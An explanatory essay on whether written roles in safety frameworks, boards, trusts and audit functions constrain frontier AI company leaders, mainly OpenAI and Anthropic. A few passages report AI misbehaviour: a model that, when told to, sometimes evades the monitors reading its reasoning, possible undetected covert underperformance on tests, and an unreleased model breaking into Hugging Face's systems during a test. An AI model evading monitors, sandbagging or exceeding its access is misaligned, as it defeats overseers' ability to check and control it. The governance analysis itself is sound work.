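# Whether written responsibility allocations constrain the leaders of frontier AI companies

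## What the written roles are and what it would mean for them to constrain

A written responsibility allocation is a document in which an organisation names the people or bodies who decide on a risk, manage it, oversee it or check it. Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, publish such allocations for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that breaks into critical computer systems. Many appear in a safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards they require and who decides. Charters, shareholder arrangements and agreements with governments set out further powers, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. People disagree about how much these documents restrain the chief executive, who often helps write the rules and picks some of the people who apply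 them. Every delay to a release also costs the company money.

### A release at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, rates Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Models at the level below, "High", need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

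The framework also assigns responsibility for each step. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing. If safeguards are necessary, staff describe them and the risk that would remain in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision or order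 a different course.

OpenAI recorded the use of these roles for Astra in one sentence, stating that the internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The sentence does not indicate whether the group attached conditions or whether any member disagreed.

The test results for Astra left room for disagreement. In OpenAI's own tests, the model built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, then needed 12 more to adapt it to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw Astra break into browsers and phones but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. It also found that Astra, when told to, could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, and concluded that it probably could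 not reliably detect the model covertly underperforming on a test. No formula turns findings like these into a yes or a no, so it matters who makes the judgment.

The advisers' formal position at OpenAI is weak. The chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair. The chair has the final say on any decision the group has to make. OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The group does make the final decision on a few preliminary matters. It approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. In ambiguous cases it also determines whether a model falls under the framework, which matters because a model outside the framework never enters the procedure.

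The Safety and Security Committee ranks higher. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the committee could review decisions, but only the full board could reverse them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agreement with California's attorney general later that year gave the committee explicit authority of its own. It can require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

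### Boards, parents and votes

A chief executive runs a company day to day. The board of directors appoints and oversees the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive. Directors meet only occasionally and depend heavily on what management tells them. Shareholders usually elect the directors, so control over a chief executive ultimately depends on who controls those votes.

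OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement. Each is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit in a given case, but it doesn't specify when they should.

OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, and in principle its directors answer to its mission. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Many of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens the separation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought it hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter,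 who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board only as a nonvoting observer.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, and those votes give them control of the other three seats. It is less clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Versions of Anthropic's safety framework up to 2025 gave such decisions jointly to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the company's prospectus explicitly requiring management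 to defer to the board on such questions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses and recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The company, in Risk Reports; the trust may request outside review |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer in versions up to 2025; the prospectus is not explicit |
| Who may overrule | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board, though Frazier found no explicit mandate on releases |
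| Who may amend the safety framework | Chief executive or a designee, on the group's advice; the board may reverse | The company itself, which calls the policy voluntary |
| Who elects the directors | The foundation, all of them | The trust, four of seven; shareholders, three |
| Who holds voting control | The foundation, over the choice of directors | The founders, with 50.1% on general matters |

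Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no nonprofit parent or trust with a comparable hold on the board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so control rests with the larger company's board and shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta hold supervoting shares, which give them far more votes than their economic stake would, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also has the votes to replace the directors, so even a diligent and well-informed safety committee can appeal over his head only to people who depend on him for their seats.

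### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies organise risk work using the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the model and proposes a version for AI companies. The first line is the people who make the product, who also manage its risks. The second line is the risk function, often under a chief risk officer. Its specialists support the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. Management also reports to the board directly.

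The split is meant to give the board a source of information that does not pass through the chief executive. The first two lines are both part of management, so a risk officer who disagrees with the chief executive is disagreeing with their boss. The auditors report to the board separately to make up for this.

OpenAI's procedure partly fits the scheme. Research and product teams are the first line, and the Safety Advisory Group serves as the second. Its members are company leaders, so some may also run the teams whose work the group assesses. OpenAI gives internal auditors no task in the framework's decision-making practices. The Safety and Security Committee can demand information, but it has to know what to ask for.

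Schuett also collects the main criticisms of the model, which describe weaknesses that could all exist in a company whose documents are in perfect order. First-line staff have often had stronger incentives to earn profits than to limit risk. Second-line staff may be too close to the people they are supposed to challenge, or may lack the expertise to do it, and they may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Several layers of checking can also lead everyone to think somebody else is in charge.

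Much of the guidance on AI risk addresses confusion about roles, which is a different problem from constraining leaders. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on a US government standard under which companies document who does what about AI risks and make the roles clear to everyone. It advises developers to repeat the most important risk steps whenever they decide whether to proceed or stop. This is sensible, because a warning that reaches nobody in particular is easily lost. But clear roles only establish whose job it is to warn the chief executive, and don't help an adviser whom the chief executive has heard and intends to ignore.

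### What a role allows its holder to do

A role's possible powers can be roughly ranked by what a determined leader must do to get past them.

The weakest power is the right to be informed. OpenAI promises its Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", and Anthropic has been formally required since April 2026 to brief its trust regularly. A leader can inform such a body and then carry on as planned. The right still matters because a body that hears about a release too late cannot use any stronger power it may have.

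A right to object on record constrains the leader more. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this right, since it gives reasons for its recommendation and OpenAI has committed to documenting them. If the chief executive goes ahead despite an objection, a director, judge or journalist may later read the record. How much this deters the chief executive depends on who can see it. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, within limits for sensitive material. Anthropic's trust has a related power to call for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. It must approve the reviewers the company selects, so management would not have sole control over who could object.

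When a person or group can delay or veto a decision, the leader cannot proceed until they agree or someone higher steps in. OpenAI's committee has this power over releases, but the advisory group does not, because of the ban on filibusters. Delay is milder than a veto, though a few weeks can hurt the company when a competitor is about to launch.

The power to dismiss is formally the strongest check on a leader, because it applies to everything the leader does. A board usually holds it over the chief executive. OpenAI's foundation holds it over OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's trust holds it over four of Anthropic's. But it is poorly suited to stopping a single release. Directors who can only dismiss must either accept a release they think is dangerous or remove a person whom staff and investors may want back. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days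 later. For a single release, a veto that the safety committee is prepared to use may restrain a chief executive more than a power of dismissal that everyone expects to go unused.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group also reviews proposed changes to the framework itself and makes a recommendation. As in the ordinary procedure, the chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The person whom the rules are supposed to limit can therefore approve changes to them. When OpenAI released Astra, it had already announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

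OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a slightly different process for changes. Executive leadership, the advisory group and several senior officers may propose amendments, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is a weaker phrase than "for approval". OpenAI then publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. The section on who is responsible for managing risk mostly names legal entities, and it refers to the Preparedness Framework for detail on release decisions.

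Some roles are harder to alter. The safety committee's authority to halt a release rests on the agreement with California, so a new version of the Preparedness Framework would not remove it. Stokel-Walker notes that changes to Anthropic's structure of trust and votes need the consent of several parties, whereas Anthropic (2026) calls its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a "voluntary framework". If a chief executive can delete a veto, it is little more than a right to object, because deleting it may cause embarrassment but does not stop the release.

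### What would count as evidence

A written role constrains a leader when it impedes something the leader wants to do, and the leader either does not do it or suffers serious consequences for doing it. Serious consequences would include a lost quarter of revenue, the resignation of senior staff or a public quarrel with the board, but not irritation at a meeting.

Executive override means that a senior executive sets aside, bypasses or replaces the people whose written role is to limit risk. An override need not break any rule. Under the framework, a chief executive of OpenAI could release a model against the advisory group's recommendation, or without waiting for one, and could let troublesome members' terms run out. A company's perfect compliance with its own documents is therefore poor evidence that they constrain anyone.

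The weeks before Astra's release show how hard it is to apply the test for constraint. In the summer of 2026 another unreleased OpenAI model, running a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. These delays were costly, and they are roughly what one would expect under the framework for a model approaching the Critical level, but a prudent or frightened management would have done the same without a framework. They would count as constraint only if there were some sign that the chief executive wanted to press on and that the advisory group or the committee prevented it.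 OpenAI describes the delays only as steps the company took.

The first difficulty in telling whether a rule constrains a leader is that the leader may already agree with it. A chief executive who thinks a safeguard is necessary will install it anyway, so the rule requiring it goes untested. Years of compliance may mean that the rule is strong, or only that it has not yet been hard to follow. Leaders' wishes are also mostly private, and outsiders learn of them through announced launch dates, court testimony or leaked messages.

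A second difficulty is that successful checks get little publicity. Suppose the advisory group tells a product team in March that its safeguards are too weak. The team repairs them, the group recommends release in May, and the chief executive agrees. The role has worked, perhaps against strong resistance, but the public record contains only a favourable recommendation. The team may also guess what the group would say and never propose the weaker version. Failures produce dismissals, resignations and lawsuits, which journalists write about. A count of publicly known cases will therefore make written roles look less effective than they are, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

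Outsiders have trouble establishing even basic facts. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before; OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If a newspaper and a company can disagree about whether a safety team exists, outsiders have little hope of learning how often its advice prevailed. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well these companies govern themselves, because the law does not make them publish much. Voluntary disclosure helps somewhat. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomes Anthropic's new Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

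Older industries have used such roles for decades, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The model is common: in a 2015 survey he cites of 14,518 internal audit professionals, three quarters said that their organisations followed it. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the sample was small and the survey recorded perceptions rather than measured changes in risk. Schuett suggests that researchers cannot run randomised trials on company structure, and that firms implement the model too differently for easy comparison. He treats scandals at companies that had the model as weak evidence against it, since they may have implemented it badly, and its popularity as equally weak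 evidence in its favour, since firms may keep it out of habit.

The remaining evidence is a small number of cases in which a leader's actions visibly conflicted with a written role. They deserve close reading, with some allowance for the fact that they exclude disputes colleagues settled in private.

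## The view that well-designed roles do bind leaders

Defenders of written roles think that a chief executive's freedom depends heavily on what other people in the company know and can prove. They argue that a danger is much harder to ignore if directors learn of it early from someone the chief executive cannot silence. Jonas Schuett of GovAI has argued this for AI companies in the most detail, beginning with his paper on the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) then makes the case for internal auditors in particular. Both papers build on the work of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association that published the current version of the model in 2020.

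### How a board learns of a danger

The law makes the board responsible for overseeing risk, but the board gets most of its information from the executives it has to judge, who may tell directors only what the directors seem to want to hear. Schuett treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (the board) relies on agents (the executives) who know far more about the work. A chief executive doesn't need to defy the board to avoid its scrutiny, because directors who never hear that the cybersecurity tests went badly have no reason to question a release.

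A chief risk officer who can speak to the board directly narrows the gap. The IIA accepts such a reporting line, and notes that the law requires one at some financial institutions. But it also says that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, so the board still needs the head of internal audit to tell it how far to trust the risk officer's assessment of how large the risk is.

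At AI companies, the researchers who want to finish a model often run the tests that show whether it is dangerous, and Schuett thinks they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in on the discussion of results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also ask how the company chose its tests, since a capability that nobody tested for will not appear in any report. A safety framework may require a pause when safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that the people applying the rule have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Because staff can fill in every form correctly after they have already made up their minds, Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings and interview people as well as read documents.

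Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply the idea to the decision procedure. The auditors they propose would check where somebody must approve a model, how staff raise concerns with senior people, and what controls exist on overriding a safety decision. If a company released a model without a required safety sign-off, the auditors could open an unscheduled review. These audits are relatively cheap because they rely on interviews and documents, and their findings stay valid for longer than the results of model tests.

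Audits may still be too slow to keep up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, and they expect even a rapid review to take six to eight weeks. An annual audit would cover about three models that had already been released.

Auditors could also hear complaints from employees. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model seeks power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer may distrust anyone who answers to management, and going to the press could spread dangerous details. An auditor works inside the company but outside management, and can take the matter to the board.

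### Named owners and recorded breaches

Schuett would give every risk an owner, starting with the manager of a particular product or research project and ending with one senior executive, so that nobody can assume somebody else is in charge. He advises against splitting the final responsibility between executives because that dilutes it.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, contains much the same scheme. A company can meet the chapter's requirement for clear responsibilities by giving oversight to a board committee and ownership of the risks to the executives who run research or products. An executive who must not run research or products monitors the risks. Somebody such as a head of audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

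Naming one person as the owner of a task works by changing what that person can expect later, not by forcing anyone to act. If a model is released with untested safeguards and one person was responsible for testing them, a director knows whom to ask. Because the owner knows this in advance, they have a reason either to do the tests or to put in writing that the chief executive cancelled them.

Written rules can also bind leaders. Where a company has no rule, releasing a model with weak safeguards is a judgment call, and critics need technical knowledge to dispute it. If a rule requires an outside test before release, a release without one is a breach that an engineer, a director or a journalist can recognise without understanding the model. The chief executive can still go ahead, but has to break the rule, obtain an exception or change the rule, and all of these are likely to leave a record.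 Some companies also give staff a way to report breaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's commitment to let employees anonymously report violations to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the directors if the complaint concerns that officer.

Written commitments need precise wording to bind leaders. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A company that promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. California can fine companies for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

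Companies can also rewrite a rule before it becomes inconvenient. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them, but it had dropped the commitment by August. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, but a later version of its framework says only that it "may" do so if monitoring shows the need. Either company can now skip the step without breaking its own rules. Still, Stelling and colleagues could document the changes only because both companies had published the earlier wording, which gives some support to the defenders' argument. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or merely wanted more discretion. The European Commission's code addresses this by requiring companies to record how and why they changed a framework.

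### The conditions for an independent risk function

Schuett and the IIA do not expect any of this to work if the chief executive can dismiss the adviser or withhold resources from them. Under the IIA's model, the head of audit reports primarily to the board, which also hires and fires them. The board approves the audit plan, provides the resources for it and meets the head of audit without management present. Auditors must have free access to the people and data they need, and they decline to vouch for work they recently ran.

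The IIA's model does not mention the audit head's salary or bonus, but Gomez and colleagues want auditors insulated from incentives tied to developing or releasing models. That condition is hard to meet at a fast-growing company, because an auditor whose savings are mostly company shares has a financial stake in every launch, even if no bonus depends on it.

Staffing is difficult too. The European Commission's code lists people, money, information and computing power among the resources that risk staff need. Without computing power, a team cannot repeat a test and has to accept the developers' results. Schuett says few candidates understand both AI and auditing, and suggests training people from each field in the other. Gomez and colleagues would combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists, partly because an entirely internal team can seem to be judging its own work.

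The strongest of these protections are for auditors. The IIA leaves it to companies and their regulators to decide whether a chief risk officer reports to the board, and does not ask that the board control the officer's appointment or dismissal. The head of safety testing at an AI company usually has a job more like the risk officer's than the auditor's, so a company could follow the model and still leave its safety lead without these protections.

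Few AI companies have published anything close to the full design. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, mostly in versions from 2025, from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Ten companies got at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Far fewer described who may challenge that decision. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure published commitments, so a company may have auditors it does not mention. But if the documents are roughly accurate, failures at AI companies are weak evidence against the full design, because hardly any of these companies have tried it.

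### An invented example

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its rules require a written assessment from the safety lead, Ana, before any release. In mid-May Ana concludes that the safeguards against cyberattacks fail too often, but the chief executive wants to keep the date.

In the first version of the company, Ana reports only to the chief executive, who can dismiss her. He can withhold her assessment from the directors and tell them that the safety review is complete. He can ask her to soften it, and if she refuses, he can replace her with someone who will. None of this breaks the rule, which requires an assessment but does not require anyone else to read it.

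In the second version, Ana sends the assessment to the board and the chief executive at the same time, so he can no longer hide it in a drawer. Only the board can dismiss her, so to get rid of her he has to ask the directors who have just read her warning. However, he still sets her bonus and budget and decides when her team receives the model.

| What the chief executive might do | Ana reports only to him | Ana also reports to the board, which alone can dismiss her |
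|---|---|---|
| Hide the assessment from the directors | Open | Closed |
| Dismiss Ana | Open | Closed, unless the board agrees |
| Press her to soften the assessment | Open | Harder, though he still sets her bonus |
| Cut her staff or computing budget | Open | Open, but she can complain to the board |
| Send her the final model on 30 May | Open | Open, but she can complain to the board |
| Give cyber risk to another team | Open | Open, unless the board must approve the change |
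| Release the model despite her warning | Open | Open, but the directors know |
| Persuade the board that she is wrong | Unnecessary | Open |
| Replace the directors | Unnecessary | Open, if he controls the votes |

The conditions on pay, staffing and access would close several of the remaining gaps. The board could set Ana's pay and budget, and the rules could guarantee her team three weeks with the final model. Stopping the release would take a different power, such as a veto for Ana or a requirement that the board approve each launch. Her job description can't deal with the last two rows, because they concern the board.

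### A board that knows and does nothing

The argument accounts for how a board learns of a problem, but it also depends on the board acting, and directors may be unwilling. They may share the chief executive's optimism or fear losing ground to a competitor. Part-time directors may also lack the knowledge to judge who is right when a safety lead and the chief executive disagree about test results, and they usually know the chief executive better.

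Directors who are willing to constrain executives may still be unable to do so. OpenAI's directors reportedly felt in 2023 that Sam Altman had withheld important information, and Schuett presents their dispute as a warning about boards and executives knowing different things. He admits it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. Better evidence might have helped the directors win over staff and investors after they dismissed Altman, or it might have made no difference.

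The papers also acknowledge that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that people in other industries complain that auditors arrive too late or side with management. There is little evidence on how much this matters, as the lack of good studies of the three lines model suggests. Schuett does cite research linking internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies that associates first- and second-line practices with better financial results. Neither finding concerns a chief executive who wanted to take a risk and had to give it up. Gomez and colleagues concede that oversight that looks good on paper can fail under commercial pressure. They cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed vulnerabilities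 it knew about.

Schuett replies that these weaknesses are reasons to set up the roles carefully, not reasons against having them. A company needs both the structure and capable people willing to use it. The board is the right audience because it has more influence over management than anyone else. It can replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit ahead of safety, or block a particular deal. It may also have selfish reasons to listen. An audit might have delayed OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4 by weeks or months, but Schuett points out that rushing can be costly too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

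The appeal to self-interest is sound for embarrassing products but weaker for severe risks, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company and might come long after a profitable launch. Schuett's case does not depend on it. He wants outside auditors and independent testers to complement the internal ones, and expects governments will eventually have to regulate, possibly by making internal audit compulsory. He calls the audit function an "obvious first step" and acknowledges that it might not be enough.

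This more modest claim is easier to defend, but it holds more strongly at some companies than at others. Reporting to the board helps an auditor most where the chief executive cannot choose the directors. Even an auditor with every protection on the IIA's list would therefore gain least from it at Meta or SpaceX, where the chief executive can.

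## The view that written roles yield to investors, staff and founders

Sceptics think a chief executive can defeat a board without holding the votes to replace it. An AI company needs money, skilled staff and computing power, and the people who supply them can leave. If those people side with the chief executive, the directors may be unable to use their written powers without wrecking the company. OpenAI's board was in this position in November 2023, when large numbers of staff threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft.

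### How owners with consciences sell a safety policy

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made an older version of the argument, about shareholders, in 2017. They argued that control of a public company tends to pass to people who will drop a costly social aim, which they called "amoral drift". They assume that people avoid doing harm when they feel responsible for it, and that someone who owns a tiny part of a company rarely feels responsible, so their argument does not rely on shareholders being greedy. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their reasoning and adapts it to AI companies.

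In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 owners with one share each and follows a safety policy. The policy lowers the value of each share from $11 to $10, costing the owners $100 in total, but spares people outside the company $300 of harm. A buyer who plans to end the policy offers $10.60 a share. The buyer needs 51 shares to take control, and can then force the remaining owners to sell at $10 a share. Each owner feels every dollar of harm they cause to outsiders as a loss of 50 cents.

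| | Someone who owns all 100 shares | Someone who owns one share |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selling | $60 | $0.60 |
| Chance that this owner's decision ends the policy | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm to outsiders, as the owner feels it | $150 | $0.15 |
| Decision | Refuse | Sell |

A single owner of the whole company would refuse to sell. Someone who owns one share can save the policy by refusing only if exactly 50 others sell, making hers the deciding 51st share. If she expects most of them to sell, she might put the chance of that at one in 1,000. A thousandth of $150 is 15 cents, which is less than the 60 cents she gains by selling, so she sells. The other owners reason the same way. All the owners together gain $60, the buyer gains $40, and outsiders lose $300.

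The owners would have kept the policy if they had voted on it. An owner's vote matters only if it decides the result, and then it determines both the harm and the money. But an owner who sells gets her 60 cents whether or not her share decides the result.

Even without a takeover, directors who fear such a buyer can drop the policy themselves and keep their seats. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the value of the shares. This belief has the same effect even when there is no prospective buyer.

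Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder can resist the drift by writing the social aim into the company's charter, keeping shares with extra votes, or setting up a board that shareholders cannot remove. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used such defences. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but its founders kept a narrow majority of the votes. A buyer therefore cannot win control by persuading small shareholders, one at a time, to sell.

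### People whom the company cannot replace

Roberto Tallarita, a law scholar at Harvard, was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies, in a *Harvard Business Review* article in December 2023. He pointed out that an outsider can get around a company's defences against shareholders by hiring its staff. As Gatti's 2024 review for Jotwell summarises the argument, Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI's board, but it could hire Altman and his colleagues, which came close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Any tightly constrained company has this weakness if its staff can take their knowledge to a company without the constraints, because hiring them doesn't require the approval of whoever holds the votes.

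The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls people with this kind of leverage "superstakeholders". They are employees and suppliers whom the company cannot do without and who hold large stakes in its future profits. Young companies pay such people in shares because they seldom have enough cash to hire them. Staff on a plain salary have some reason to be cautious, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Staff with shares also gain from any big success, and AI researchers can easily find other work if the gamble fails. An early 2024 share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so the value of employees' shares had nearly tripled.

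Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft could therefore stop the work if it disliked a board's decision, which is more than an ordinary investor can do by complaining, suing or selling.

On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic limited shareholders' influence over their boards, but then gave shares to staff and suppliers who could do more damage. The chapter also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that having no shareholders to answer to and being far from the daily business may have kept OpenAI's directors from seeing how weak their position was and how employees and Microsoft would react.

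A founder's strength in such a dispute depends partly on what employees expect each other to do. An engineer who would lose a job by resigning alone may soon be doing the same work for a new employer if several hundred colleagues leave too, and the founder is the obvious person for them to follow. In *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson compare the staff's action to unionisation without a union, and think Altman's return could encourage employees elsewhere to defy unpopular boards.

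Investors also influence a company before any dispute begins. Tallarita argues that a company with a perfect ban on putting profit first would raise less money than competitors with vaguer promises. It could keep its rules and fall behind. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see a lasting conflict in companies that raise billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever given such people power over investors. The arrangement failed at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI has had one crisis, and Anthropic has only just gone public. Three companies are too few to establish a failure rate, but they give investors little reason for confidence.

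Tallarita and Zingales have since returned to the subject. Zingales co-hosted Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, a podcast episode on OpenAI's conversion and what happens when leaders violate a company's founding purpose. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (November 2026), Tallarita and Kevin Frazier discussed Anthropic's share offering and what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

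### When a threat to dismiss a leader is credible

A board's power to dismiss a chief executive is a deterrent only if the chief executive believes the board would use it. Staff, capital and computing power may all leave with the chief executive, so the threat is credible only if the directors think what remains would serve the company's mission better than the company does now.

Directors rarely know in advance who will leave, so they have to weigh the possibilities. Let *K* stand for how well the mission fares if the leader stays, *S* for how well it fares if the leader goes and the others stay, and *L* for how well it fares if the others leave too. If *p* is the chance that they leave, dismissal serves the mission when

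(1 − *p*) × *S* + *p* × *L* > *K*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the directors score these outcomes at 50 for *K*, 80 for *S* and 10 for *L*. They should dismiss the leader only if they think the chance of a walkout is below about 43%. A petition signed by most of the staff could push their estimate above that threshold in an afternoon, without any change in the leader's conduct. A leader who expects such a petition therefore has little reason to fear the board.

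Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". That is a hope for *S*, a healthy company led by someone else. It would not by itself justify standing by the dismissal once *L* became more likely than *S*.

The value of *L* depends on the company's mission. Directors who serve shareholders would score it close to zero, since a company without staff earns nothing. Directors whose duty is to humanity might score it higher than *K* if they thought the company's work was dangerous enough. They could then dismiss the leader whatever the staff did. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson leave open whether destroying OpenAI could have been consistent with its board's mission.

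However, *L* also has to include what the departing staff do next. If they resume the same work at a competitor with no safety mission, closing the company achieves little and may make things worse. A board has a better case for accepting the loss if rebuilding would take the researchers years, or if their new employer has to follow equally strict rules.

Boards can improve their position in advance by preparing a successor whom staff trust, buying computing power from more than one supplier, and changing how they pay people. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers shares that pay out over three years depending on whether the company meets safety goals. It suggests that an outside body measure safety, rather than a board that may itself have drifted. But a three-year award cannot deter someone whose work causes harm in ten years, and few researchers would accept a much longer wait for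 their pay.

A company could also raise money from investors who care about its mission, so that it can pay staff in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and others that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either kind would make abandoning the mission expensive for the existing owners. The main objection in the chapter is that too few people might buy them, given how much money AI companies need.

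### Whether internal roles are useless or need outside help

Some sceptics conclude that internal roles have no effect. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece written just after Altman's return, calls the nonprofit board "entirely subordinate to Altman", and Altman subordinate to the financial interests that had reinstated him. An analysis on LexBlog makes a more careful case from a February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate governance structure, did not visibly resist. The analysis attributes Anthropic's resistance to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

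This comparison is weak evidence about whether written roles constrain leaders, because at Anthropic the chief executive was the one resisting and no written role had to stop him. It does suggest that a structure cannot be relied on to make up for a leader's lack of courage. The LexBlog analysis also accepts that structure can make a failure visible, which has some value.

The argument about superstakeholders explains why directors struggle to remove a chief executive whom everyone wants to keep, but it doesn't show that written roles are useless. Employees who would resign over such a removal are much less likely to resign because a safety committee has delayed a release by three weeks. A modest power like this may hold because nobody thinks it is worth a revolt. But if the chief executive ignores the committee, the directors again have to rely on threatening dismissal.

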